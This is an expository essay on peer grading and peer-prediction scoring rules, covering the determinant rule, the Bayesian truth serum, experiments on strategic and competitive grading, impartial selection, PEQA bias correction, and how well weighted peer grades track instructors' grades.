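When honest grading is an equilibrium, a student maximizes her expected score by grading honestly if her classmates do too. In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, Kong (2019) aimed for dominance, where honest reporting gives the highest expected score whatever strategies the others use. Her rule needs no prior knowledge and works with two graders.

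With two grades it takes four papers that both graders have read, split into two pairs. For each pair of papers, the rule counts how often the graders gave each combination of grades and computes a determinant:

$$D = n_{\text{good,good}}\,n_{\text{bad,bad}} - n_{\text{good,bad}}\,n_{\text{bad,good}}.$$

If both graders call the first paper good and the second bad, $D$ is 1. If they disagree on which one is good, $D$ is −1. If either grader gives both papers the same grade, $D$ is 0. A grader's score is the product of the two determinants, so a student who always says "good" gets 0.

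In the running example, the expected $D$ is 0.205 for honest graders, and the expected score is its square, 0.042. An honest student gets a nonzero score on only about one in 18 sets of four papers. On a five-grade scale, two students would need ten papers in common, so this scoring can't be used when students grade three to six papers per assignment.

Dominance here also allows ties. If Ann's classmates all say "good" without reading, every strategy earns her 0, so reading the papers doesn't raise her score. Kong's guarantees cover what a grader reports once she has formed an impression, but not whether she makes the effort to form one.

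The proof that honest reporting is dominant assumes that a grader treats each paper separately and applies the same strategy to all of them. But students see the whole pile and may hesitate to fail everyone in it. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) finds that when graders can choose all their grades together, honest reporting is still an equilibrium but is no longer dominant.

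His counterexample has perfect graders and papers that are equally likely to be good or bad. If both graders ignore the papers and write "good, bad, good, bad", both determinants are 1 and so is the score. Honest graders average only 1/4, because a pair of papers often doesn't contain one good and one bad. With the 80% and 90% of the running example, honest graders would average 0.042, while the pattern would still score 1. Showing each grader the papers in a different order would break up this pattern, but students could still base a pattern on the titles.

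### Asking for a forecast as well

All these rules except the first get their knowledge of chance agreement from grades for other papers. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gets it from the graders' expectations about a single question. Each person gives her own answer and forecasts what share of people will give each answer. Her answer then earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average forecast share}},$$

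where the average is a geometric mean. She also earns a separate score for the accuracy of her forecast.

Suppose 30% of graders notice a flaw in an essay and call the essay bad, but the average forecast was that only 15% would. "Bad" then scores $\ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69$, while "good" scores $\ln(0.70/0.85) = -0.19$. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than graders predicted. Under the consensus rule, the graders who noticed the flaw would have lost marks for reporting it.

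The rule relies on people treating their own impression as evidence of what others will see. A grader who has found the flaw expects more "bad" grades than one who has missed it. She therefore believes the average forecast for "bad" is too low, so "bad" is the better answer for her.

Honest reporting is the highest-scoring equilibrium, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this requires a very large number of people to answer each question. In a class, each paper gets only a few graders. A later version works with small groups, but everyone gets the maximum score if they all give the same answer without reading the paper.

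The guarantees differ in strength, and the stronger ones come with conditions that are easy to overlook:

| Rule | What honest reporting is | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from one report | An equilibrium | Designer and raters know the probabilities |
| Agreement minus chance | The best-paying equilibrium, tied with inversion | Two grades; effortless graders only guess |
| Correlated agreement | An equilibrium that none beats; better than not looking | Designer knows which grades go together, or has many papers to learn it from |
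| Determinant | Dominant, with ties | Each grader treats every paper separately |
| Bayesian truth serum | The best-paying equilibrium | Very many answers to each question |

### When graders see more than they can report

The theorems mostly assume that a grader's impression is one of the available grades. In practice, she may think a paper barely deserves a pass, and then her best report depends on where the pass line is.

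*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses scoring by plain agreement when graders' impressions vary continuously. In one example, an impression is the sum of the paper's quality and the grader's private error, both with the same bell-shaped spread. Suppose the teacher wants only the best 30% of papers to pass, and Ann reads a paper that seems to her exactly on the pass line. In this model, 62% of her classmates would fail it, so she can expect a higher score for agreement if she fails it too. Other graders do the same, so the pass line rises until everyone fails every paper.

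Subtracting chance agreement lowers the passing line instead of raising it. A classmate would pass the paper Ann is grading with probability 0.38 but passes only 30% of papers in general, so Ann expects a score of 0.08 for a pass and −0.08 for a fail. The line keeps falling until it reaches the median, where half the papers pass. This is much better than a class that fails everyone, but the teacher no longer sets the standard for passing.

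Frongillo and colleagues found similar limits for the determinant rule and for the small-group version of the truth serum. They suggest asking for a finer grade, such as low, medium or high, scoring it by correlated agreement, and letting the teacher convert it to pass or fail, which gives the teacher more cutoffs to choose from. Miller and colleagues had already encountered the problem in 2004. They could guarantee honest use of coarse categories when there were only two types of product, and even then the method determined the boundaries between categories.

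### Letter grades and bonuses

Most of these rules make honesty the best way to raise a grader's *expected* score, but a student who needs one more point for an A cares about the chance of getting it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty can stop being an equilibrium when the reward is a letter grade or a bonus above a threshold.

One such rule, the peer truth serum, pays a grader more for matching a classmate on a rare grade. Each match earns 1 divided by the grade's frequency. In the running example, that is 1.35 for "good" and 3.85 for "bad". If the classmate grades honestly, an honest grader expects 1.53 per paper, and one who always says "bad" expects 1. But the honest grader earns 3.85 with probability 0.17, and the one who always says "bad" earns it with probability 0.26, so a student who needs 3.85 on her last paper has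 a better chance if she grades it "bad" without reading it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. Then every student who prefers a higher score should be honest, whatever the grade boundaries. A simple way to achieve this is to convert the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues had suggested for raters who dislike risk. But the lottery adds luck, which makes the result a worse measure of the grader's effort.

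Their own rule, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many papers count as good. If that number is five out of ten and a student calls eight good, the software changes three of those eight to bad at random before comparing her grades with a classmate's. A student who calls everything good has five grades changed at random and matches an honest classmate on about half the papers, compared with about 64% for an honest student in the running example. Honesty is guaranteed to maximise the chance of reaching any given score only when there are two possible grades, such as good and bad. With more, it maximises the expected score but not necessarily that chance.

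Yu (2026) gives a simpler method for rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Two graders rank the same papers, and each earns points for the pairs of papers that they put in the same order. Under several standard statistical models of ranking, a grader whose partner is honest has the best chance of reaching any given score by also being honest. Two honest graders also score higher than two who share some other strategy, provided that strategy doesn't depend on how the papers are labelled. The result therefore doesn't cover ranking papers alphabetically by title. Ranking by length is outside the model, and two graders who did it would agree on every pair.

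### What people do when they play

Miller and colleagues argued that people would probably report honestly even where other equilibria exist, because they can't easily communicate and may have scruples. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,988 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk.

The workers played the part of children on Halloween. In each round, a group visited a house that was equally likely to be of type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's, or type B, where 70% were. The other sweets in both types were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either kind. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each earned a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus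 equal to their average payment per round, between 10 cents and $1.50.

Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds under one of four peer-prediction payment rules. A fifth set of players played alone for a flat 90 cents per round.

| Payment rule | If all always made the same claim | Expected if all were honest | Most common equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching pays, M&M's most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | All claim M&M's, 46% of games |
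| 2. Matching pays equally | $1.50 | $0.98 | All claim gummy bears, 36% |
| 3. Making the same claim is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | Random claims, about 11% |
| 4. Making the same claim pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | All claim M&M's, under 2% |

Only about 5% of the games under the first rule and fewer than 4% under the second ended with everyone honest, and none did under the third or fourth. Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer gummy bears, but gummy bears were slightly more common, and several players said afterwards that they had used this to coordinate.

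Counting whole games understates how many players were honest, because one dishonest player out of four keeps a game from counting as honest. Between 15% and 20% of players were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules, compared with two thirds under flat pay. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

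The payment rule is not the only possible cause of the large difference between 20% and two thirds. The players on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so they had nobody to imitate. A student on flat pay has no reason to lie about a paper, but also no reason to read it. This experiment doesn't test whether peer prediction would get her to read it, because looking at a sweet takes no effort.

The fourth rule looks closest to the chance-corrected rules because it makes identical reports unprofitable, but honest reporting did not pay the most under it. If three players claimed M&M's and the fourth claimed gummy bears, the four averaged $1.15. This wasn't an equilibrium, since the fourth player earned only $0.10. Still, players who strayed from honesty could do well, and the actual average was $0.57, compared with $0.50 for honest reporting. The experiment did not test a rule that compares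 reports across different items.

The Bayesian truth serum has worked better in surveys. In one study that Gao, Mao and colleagues cite, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the serum determined their reward. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The serum heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented ones, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more honest. (*Paying for the Truth* tried peer prediction with farmers in India who reported on their neighbours.) Someone filling in a questionnaire has much less chance to learn a group's habits than someone playing 20 rounds of a game with the same people, and a course with weekly homework is more like the game.

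## Grading in one's own interest, alone or in groups

The graders in the examples so far cared about their own results and time. Many students also care how their classmates do, especially if the teacher grades on a curve. In *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024) surveyed students at a technical institute in India. Of the 549 who answered, 49% expected their classmates to grade aggressively in order to improve their own class rank. The survey asked about classmates because few students would admit to doing this themselves.

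### How far it pays to mark a rival down

Suppose $n$ students grade each paper and the work score is the mean of their grades. If Ann takes $d$ points off a rival's paper, the rival's work score falls by $d/n$. Let $r$ be what one point off the rival's work score is worth to Ann, in points of her own result, and let $\alpha d^2$ be what the error costs her as a grader. Her net gain is

$$\frac{r\,d}{n} - \alpha d^2,$$

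which is largest at

$$d^* = \frac{r}{2\alpha n}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $n = 5$, she does best to take off 0.2 points, which gains her 0.02 points and loses her 0.01 to the penalty. A heavier penalty makes the best distortion smaller but never zero, because as the distortion shrinks, the penalty for it falls much faster than the gain.

$\alpha$ is the penalty for an error on a single paper. In the typical class of de Alfaro and colleagues, the weight of 0.25 applies to the average squared error over five papers, so a one-point error on one paper adds only 0.05 to the penalty. Ann then does best by distorting the grade by a full point.

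$r$ depends on the competition. If a class of 100 is graded relative to its average, taking a point off one classmate's score lowers that average by 0.01. So $r$ is about 0.01, and a grader gains very little by marking a classmate down. But $r$ can be large when five people compete for one prize, or when the rival is just above the cutoff for a grant.

The formula also assumes that the reference grade is the one the paper deserves. If it is instead the average of the grades given by the paper's other graders, who are also the author's rivals and take off $D$ points each, Ann's best distortion is $D + 0.2$. Every grader wants to be 0.2 points below the others, so the grades fall until they reach the bottom of the scale. Spot checks, in which an instructor's grade replaces the average with probability $p$, stop the fall, and the distortion settles at $r/(2\alpha n p)$, or 0.4 points when $p$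 is 0.5.

Because reference grades are noisy, a penalty on the absolute error still leaves Ann a reason to mark rivals down. If she loses 0.25 points for each point of error and the reference always equals her honest grade, she does best to be honest, since marking a rival down by a point loses her 0.25 points and gains her only 0.1. But if the reference differs from her honest grade by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, a small shift brings her grade closer to the reference almost as often as it takes it further away. The shift then adds almost nothing to her average penalty, and she does best by marking the rival down by about 0.5 points.

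### What people do when they compete

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested competitive reviewing with a simplified version of scientific publishing. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In each round they also scored three images by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. Images with high scores went on display. In one condition, each displayed image earned its creator a fixed sum, while in the competitive condition the successful creators shared the reward.

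Under competition, many reviewers marked down images competing with their own for the same exhibition, and reviewers agreed with each other less. The images became more varied and innovative, but 620 outside raters did not find them more creative on average. By these raters' standards, competing reviewers rejected many more good images and accepted fewer weak ones than reviewers who were not competing.

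In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) measured the effect on the work itself. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality, as did a supervisor. A letter carrier from the US Postal Service later did the same and provided the reference grade.

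Some groups earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 prize for the highest output. In some of the groups with a prize, only the supervisor's assessment counted, and in the rest the peers' assessments counted too.

| Payment | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
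| Prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, peers' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted towards the prize, peers credited each other with about a fifth less than the letter carrier did. They mostly undercounted students who had produced more than themselves, reporting a lead of four envelopes as about three. They were a little harsh even when only the supervisor's assessment counted, which Carpenter and colleagues interpret as an emotional response to competition.

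Since nothing penalised inaccurate counts, a purely selfish student would have reported zero for everyone, but students reported zero in only nine of roughly 280 counts. People evidently have scruples that the formula leaves out, and they may feel less troubled by lowering a subjective quality rating than by miscounting envelopes.

The prize raised output when the supervisor decided who won it, but when peers helped decide, output fell below its level without a prize. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop to the students' expectations of their peers. Only 60% of the students in these groups expected their peers to report their output correctly, and the drop disappeared after adjustment for this expectation. But the students gave their expectations at the end of the session, after counting each other's envelopes, and those who had cheated or worked little may have been more inclined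 to say they expected cheating.

Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, gave graders even more freedom to act selfishly by letting them score their own work. In groups of five, 140 people listed unusual uses for a piece of paper and then scored all five lists for originality from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total won about $50 and the others got $5. The best strategy was to give oneself a 10 and everyone else a 0, but only eight people did so. On average, participants gave themselves 7.1 and the others 4.3.

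The prize still tended to go to better players. By an independent measure of creativity, the best player in a group won 38% of the time and the worst never won, compared with 20% each if winners had been chosen at random. These percentages are rough because there were only 28 groups. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the restraint with a model in which people dislike winning if others will think they cheated. But the players knew each other only by ID number, so a dislike of cheating itself could also explain it.

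When a journal has limited space, scruples may not be enough to keep referees honest. *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing* (Popov, 2025) models referees who have their own papers under review at the same journal. In the model, the shortage of pages distorts their incentives when they report on a rival's paper, even without favouritism or revenge.

### Ranking the neighbours for a grant

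The most thorough field test, reported in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), took place in Amravati, an Indian city of about 550,000 people. It examined whether owners of very small businesses could tell which of their neighbours would make the best use of a $100 grant. The 1,345 owners included tailors, food sellers and grocers, and earned an average of about $2.50 a day from their businesses.

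The researchers put the owners into groups of about five close neighbours and interviewed each person behind a screen. Each owner ranked the group, including herself, by how much a grant would increase each member's monthly profits. She also ranked them on things the researchers could compare with survey answers, such as income, profits and household assets. The researchers then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners and followed everyone's profits for several months. Because they chose the recipients at random, they could compare recipients with non-recipients whom the neighbours had ranked equally high.

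The neighbours' predictions were good. The average grant raised monthly profits by about 9.5% of its value (9.4% in the published version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth 2022). For owners ranked in the top third by their neighbours, the estimates were 24% to 30%. Some of this gain came from owners working longer hours, and counting their extra labour as a cost lowers the estimate to about 23%. For the bottom third, the researchers could not rule out a return of zero. Each additional neighbour's report improved the predictions, up to the four available, but adding the owner's ranking of herself did not.

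A lender could also use facts such as age, education and existing profits. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, Masetto and Ubfal (2023) reproduced the study's tables and found a coding error in its comparison between these facts and the rankings. After they corrected it, the facts predicted returns better than the rankings did, but using both still gave the best predictions. They estimated that the third of owners with the best predicted returns gained about 26% a month in profits if the prediction used only these facts, and about 38% if it also used the rankings.

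#### What happened when the rankings mattered

Half the groups heard that the rankings were only for research. The other half heard that the person ranked highest on each question would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. The prospect of extra tickets made the rankings 30 to 34% less accurate. When the rankings were only for research, an owner whom the neighbours placed ten percentiles higher was about 2.4 percentiles higher in actual income, profits or assets. When the rankings affected the lottery, this difference fell to about 1.7.

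Respondents favoured relatives and close friends, whom the researchers identified partly by asking the other group members who was close to whom. Making respondents rank their neighbours in strict order didn't noticeably reduce the distortion compared with letting them place everyone in the top fifth of the community, since a respondent could still put her cousin first.

The researchers tested the effect of stakes only on the rankings of income, profits and assets. They collected the predictions about grants before mentioning any stakes, so the 24 to 30% shows what neighbours know when they have no reason to lie. A lender who announced that rankings would decide who got the money would probably get worse predictions, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse.

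#### Paying for honesty

Hussam and colleagues offered some groups money for honest answers, using a small-group version of the Bayesian truth serum, and also asked them to predict what their neighbours would say. They did not explain the formula, but told participants that reporting their true beliefs would earn them about 100 rupees extra on average, two thirds of a day's wage. Separately, some groups had to show their rankings to each other.

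When grants were at stake and people answered in private, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of their reports about others. Public reporting had no significant effect when grants were at stake, although each measure had roughly doubled accuracy when nothing was. Public reporting may discourage lies because neighbours can object to them, but relatives may also object to an honest ranking. Combining the two measures added little to the effect of either. Neither measure changed how accurately people reported on themselves.

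The doubling is a rough estimate. The gain was 0.14, with a standard error of 0.08, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match between rankings and outcomes. When there were stakes, payments added an average of 0.09 across private and public groups. That increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but it was enough to offset most of the distortion.

The result also provides little evidence about the formula itself, because people who have never seen it can respond only to the promise that honest answers earn more. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change as people learned from experience how the payments worked. These owners met only once, unlike the players in the Halloween experiment.

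### Rules under which a report cannot help its author

Another approach removes the conflict of interest with an impartial rule, under which the grades a student gives cannot affect that student's own result. Plain averages of peer grades are impartial if the teacher uses a fixed scale and doesn't score the graders. They stop being impartial once the teacher grades on a curve or gives a prize to the best student.

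Partition methods restore impartiality for prizes and grants. For example, an organiser with 40 applicants for ten grants splits them at random into two halves, has each half grade the other, and gives five grants to each half. Applicants then grade only people they aren't competing with. But the ten best applicants may not be split evenly. If seven are in the same half, two of them lose out to weaker applicants in the other. Even with perfect graders, about one of the ten best misses out on average.

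Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Alon and colleagues studied how to select a fixed number of winners from a group whose members vote for one another. Suppose Ann and Ben compete for one prize and each can approve of the other or not. If both approve, a rule that doesn't use chance has to pick one of them, say Ann. If Ben then withdraws his approval, an impartial rule can't let that change his own result, so Ann still wins, although she now has no approvals and he has one. A random partition avoids such guaranteed failures because neither candidate is certain to win.

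Holzman and Moulin found a similar conflict when each person nominates one other person for a prize. No impartial rule can both guarantee the prize to anyone whom everyone else nominates and withhold it from anyone whom nobody nominates.

Walsh objected that impartial rules give agents no reason to grade well. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same point about the rules of Alon and colleagues and of Holzman and Moulin, which leave selfish agents indifferent between all possible reports. A course mark that includes a grader score cannot be strictly impartial, because the student's own grading is meant to affect it.

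One response is to keep the reward for grading separate from what the graders are competing for. Ann's reports then can't affect whether she gets the grant, but she can earn money for accuracy, as the business owners in Amravati did. This works if people want the money enough to make an effort, and if it doesn't matter much compared with what they could gain for a friend.

Another reply is to keep the grader score in the course mark but have students grade only people with whom they don't compete. A class could be split into two sections, each with its own curve, that grade each other's papers. But if the software scores a grader against others in her own section, she can still hurt them by giving odd grades that make their grading look inaccurate. Using three sections solves this problem. Students in sections A and B grade the papers of section C, and the software compares each A student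 only with B students. A student in section A then doesn't compete with the students she grades or with the graders whose scores her grades affect.

### Correcting the bias instead of forbidding it

Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath let competitors grade each other and use known answers to correct the resulting distortions in grades. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (2018) presented an early version, TRUPEQA, which the 2024 paper develops into PEQA (Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance).

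The instructor first grades a few papers. Each student then grades an even number of papers, at least four, without knowing which half the instructor has already graded. Her average difference from the instructor on that half estimates her bias, and the scatter of the differences around that average estimates her reliability.

For example, Cara gives two such papers a 4 and a 7, and the instructor gave them a 6 and an 8. Her grades were 2 points and 1 point too low, so her estimated bias is −1.5. After correcting for that bias, her errors are half a point in either direction, so her estimated reliability is 2. If she gives a third paper a 5, the software corrects the grade to 6.5.

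The software then combines the corrected grades:

$$\hat q_i = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,\mu + \sum_u \sqrt{\tau_u}\,(g_{iu} - b_u)}{\sqrt{\gamma} + \sum_u \sqrt{\tau_u}},$$

where $\mu$ and $1/\gamma$ are the mean and variance of deserved grades in past exams. Suppose these are 7 and 4, and the third paper's other grader, Dev, gave it an 8 with no bias and a reliability of 0.5. Cara's grade counts twice as much as Dev's, and the paper gets a 7.

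After seeing their grades, students can ask the instructor to regrade their papers. Finally, each grader earns a score for how much her grade improved the result. If the squared error on a paper would have been 4 without her grade and is 1 with it, she earns $3\alpha$.

#### Why it should work on competitive students

Lowering every grade she gives doesn't help Cara. If she takes three more points off each one, her estimated bias falls by three and the software adds the points back.

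When students can appeal for a regrade, a grader's carelessness helps her rivals rather than hurting them. Suppose she carelessly grades a rival's paper a point too high half the time and a point too low the other half. The rival keeps the extra point when the error favours him and appeals when it doesn't, so he gains half a point on average. A competitive grader therefore has an additional reason to grade accurately.

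According to the theorem, a grader's bias doesn't affect her expected utility, and higher reliability always increases it, whatever the other graders do. The theorem assumes that a student cares at least as much about her own score as about all her rivals' scores combined, and that grading well takes no extra effort. When grading well does take extra effort, a modified score compensates students for their rivals' success, and the level of effort that is best for the class as a whole is then an equilibrium.

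This result requires the square roots in the formula. With weights proportional to reliability itself, as in the Vancouver algorithm, a very careless grader's grades get almost no weight, so her errors do little to raise her rivals' scores. Some ways of scoring graders would then not make careful grading worthwhile.

The grader score can reward a mistake that raises a grade, because the software treats the computed grade as correct if nobody appeals it. Suppose a paper deserves a 6, the other graders' reports would give it a 6, and Cara's mistake raises it to 7. The author doesn't appeal, so by the published formula Cara earns $\alpha$ for moving the grade to its "correct" value. If her mistake had lowered the grade to 5, the author would have appealed and she would have lost $\alpha$.

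#### The classroom test

Chakraborty and colleagues tried PEQA with 42 students in a programming course. In a separate session, 27 students from the course received the median of their peer grades, with no score for their own grading. Everyone graded quizzes in three rounds, and the researchers paid them by final rank, from 650 rupees for the top quarter down to 50 for the bottom quarter.

In the first two rounds, students in both sessions graded almost without bias. In the last round, they marked each other down by about 16% of the available points under both rules. PEQA still corrected the results, with only one of its 42 final grades in that round wrong, by half a point, compared with four of 27 under the median. The theorem predicts only that bias won't help students under PEQA, not that they will be unbiased.

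Most of PEQA's procedure was unnecessary in this test. When the researchers treated the correct grades for some papers in the median session as known and subtracted each grader's estimated bias, the median gave no wrong grades. Weighting by reliability could add little because the answers were clearly right or wrong and the students worked under supervision. The test therefore supports correcting for bias, but it hardly tests whether PEQA makes students grade more carefully.

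The correction also depends on students treating all papers alike. If Ann recognises the work of her closest rival and marks down only that paper, her grades on the known papers won't show any bias. Chakraborty and colleagues found no sign that students were harsher on the other papers, but the evidence was weak ($p = 0.09$). They suggest using separate known papers of high and low quality, in case students mark down only good work.

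Students can spot a known paper, like any hidden test paper, if it turns up in too many piles. In a class of 100 where each student grades four papers, the method can run with as few as three known papers. Each would then go to about 67 students, while an ordinary paper would go to two or three. With 33 known papers, each would go to only about six students, but the instructor would have to grade a third of the class's papers.

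Two known papers per student are also very few for estimating reliability. If Cara is off by the same amount on both, which can easily happen with whole-number grades, her estimated reliability is infinite and her grade alone decides the result. The software therefore needs an upper limit on estimated reliability.

### Small groups that trade favours

Students can also raise each other's grades. If Ann and Ben each add $d$ points to the other's paper, both gain $d/n$ and both incur the accuracy penalty. This is the earlier problem with $r = 1$, since each gains the full value of a point on their own work score. With $\alpha = 0.25$ per paper and five graders, they gain most by adding 0.4 points each. If the penalty applies to the average over five papers, they gain most by adding two points each.

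A larger group can also distort the reference grade. If three of a paper's five graders are the author's friends and agree on an inflated grade, the consensus rule penalises the two honest graders more than the friends. To do this, the group needs a majority only among the graders of its own papers, not in the whole class.

Groups of reviewers have colluded at computer science conferences. In 2021, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described how authors who were also reviewers secretly shared the titles of their papers, although reviewers were not supposed to know whose work they were judging. They hid their connections, asked for one another's papers when reviewers stated their preferences, and wrote glowing reviews. Some journals have had a similar problem because they invited authors to suggest reviewers. According to The Conversation, some of these reviewers were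 accomplices, and others were the authors themselves using secret accounts.

Random assignment makes such deals much less effective. In a class of 100 where each student grades five papers, each of Ann's friends has about a 5% chance of getting her paper. If three friends agree to add four points to any grade they give her, the deal raises her expected work score by only 0.12 points, compared with 2.4 if all three could choose her paper.

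Conferences can't assign papers completely at random, because reviewers need to understand them. In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues proposed a compromise that limits the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. On data from a real conference, a limit of 50% still achieved over 90% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and papers. Under that limit, two authors who want to review each other's papers would both succeed only about a quarter of the time, if the two assignments are independent. An organiser can also forbid direct swaps, but three authors can get around this if each helps the next in a circle.

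A teacher could also look for manipulation in the grades themselves, but it is hard to detect in a single student's grades. Suppose the errors in honest grades have a standard deviation of one point, and a student grades five papers, two of them by rivals, whom she marks down by 0.2 points. The difference between her average error on rivals' papers and on the others has a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to detect a bias of 0.2. In a class of 100 such students who give 500 grades, about half of them to rivals, the standard error is about 0.09 and the same bias is just detectable.

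Stelmakh, Shah and Singh developed a statistical test for detecting manipulation in groups whose members rank each other's work. The test checks whether people's submitted rankings improved the final position of their own work more than honest rankings would have, and it limits the probability of a false alarm. In their experiment, participants had a reason to manipulate their rankings, and the test reliably detected the manipulation.

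Such a test can show that the students in a class, taken together, grade in their own interest, but not which students do. A positive result is therefore a reason to change how the next assignment is graded, for example by not having competitors grade each other, rather than to take marks off anyone. Evidence against particular students has to come from elsewhere, such as messages in which they agreed to trade grades. High grades between two friends prove little, since people who study together may make the same choices in their work and sincerely think those choices are good.

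## Whether the scores track real ability

Peer grades can be wrong even when nobody games them. The error left in the consensus grade depends on whether graders make the same mistakes and how well the software can tell good graders from bad ones.

### What weighting can repair

Suppose three unbiased graders judge a paper independently, and their errors have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2 points. The error variance of their mean is (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1, so the mean is no more accurate than the best grader alone. Weighting the graders in proportion to their reliability (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6) cuts the variance to 0.67. If the software wrongly rates the best grader as the worst and uses weights of 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12, the variance rises to 1.42.

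The weights don't have to be exact. If the best grader gets weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, the variance is

$$3w^2 - 4w + 2,$$

which is below 1 for any $w$ between 1/3 and 1. Weighting does harm when the graders are in fact equally good. Weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 then give a variance 50% higher than the plain mean does.

When each grader has graded only a few papers, software will often report differences in reliability that don't exist. If two equally reliable, unbiased graders each grade five papers, one will look at least four times as reliable as the other about 15% of the time, even if the software has the correct grade for every paper.

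No weighting can remove an error that all the graders share. If $s$ is the shared error and $e_u$ is grader $u$'s own error, the error of the consensus grade is

$$s + \sum_u w_u e_u,$$

because the weights add up to 1. When a proof deserves a 2 but every grader misses the gap in it and writes 9, every weighted average is 9. Adding more graders who miss the gap changes nothing.

An error that only some graders share can cause the software to weight graders wrongly. Suppose the two weaker graders in the example always make the same mistake as each other. The plain mean then has a variance of 1.89. A method that infers reliability from agreement will give these two more weight, and if they get 5/12 each and the stronger grader gets 1/6, the variance is 2.81. With information about the shared mistake, the software could treat the pair as one grader and reduce the variance to 0.8.

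Some errors that graders share don't change a ranking. If everyone gives every paper two points too many, the papers stay in the same order. Peer scores can therefore correlate highly with ability even when the grades are much too generous.

### Two courses with different results

Piech and colleagues could measure the error of peer grades because some submissions in their design course went to far more graders than usual, about 160 on average. For each of these submissions, they repeatedly drew four grades at random, computed a consensus grade from them, and compared it with the average of all the grades for that submission. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

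| How the consensus grade was computed | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Model with each grader's bias | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Model with bias and reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Model with bias, and reliability inferred from the grader's own work score | 5.30 | 4.73 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the model that estimates only bias. Piech and colleagues were surprised that estimating each grader's reliability added almost nothing. They generated artificial grades from their own model and found that it could not estimate reliability well from so few grades. Estimating reliability made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten submissions. A fifth grade per submission helped more than any refinement of the weights, and reduced the error to 4.19 and 4.36.

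Piech and colleagues credit 95% of the improvement to bias correction. But the model in the second row also differs from the first in not using the median and in pulling each estimate towards the class average. For bell-shaped errors, the typical error of the median of four grades is about 9% larger than that of the mean, so part of the 32% drop in the first run would probably have appeared without bias correction.

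The same kind of model brought no gain in a University of Hamburg course described in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015). The 219 students handed in 19 exercises in groups of up to three. Each student usually graded two other groups' solutions to an exercise, using a sample solution and marking criteria, so each solution received about six peer grades. One of six teaching assistants also graded it. Peer grades made up 20% of the work score, and students had to take part in the grading to pass.

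The models did very well on artificial data, where the best one was as accurate with four grades per submission as the mean was with nine. On the real grades, no model came closer to the teaching assistants' grades than the plain mean did, not even the models that learned each student's bias from some of those assistants' grades.

Sajjadi and colleagues considered the possible reasons. Each student had given about 57 grades over the semester, including those for their own group's work, so data were not scarce. Few students graded at random. The assistants differed little in their average grades, and in simulations the models beat the mean even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the correct grades. However, only one assistant graded each solution, so the researchers could not directly measure how much two assistants would disagree about the same solution.

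Two explanations fit better. The first is that there was little bias to correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, few students had a bias above 0.1, while more than half had a scatter of at least 0.14. For comparison, a student who gave every solution 0.72, the average peer grade, would have had a scatter of about 0.22. If the biases had a standard deviation of 0.05, removing them would reduce the error of the consensus grade by only about 6%. Bias correction helped much more in Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath's experiment, where competing students had marked one another down.

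The other explanation is that many graders made the same errors. Some solutions got a 0 from the assistant but moderate or high grades from the students, typically because many graders had overlooked the same mistake. Weighting the grades could add little on exercises that were easy to grade, where the mean was already good, and it could not help on the hard ones because too many graders were wrong in the same way.

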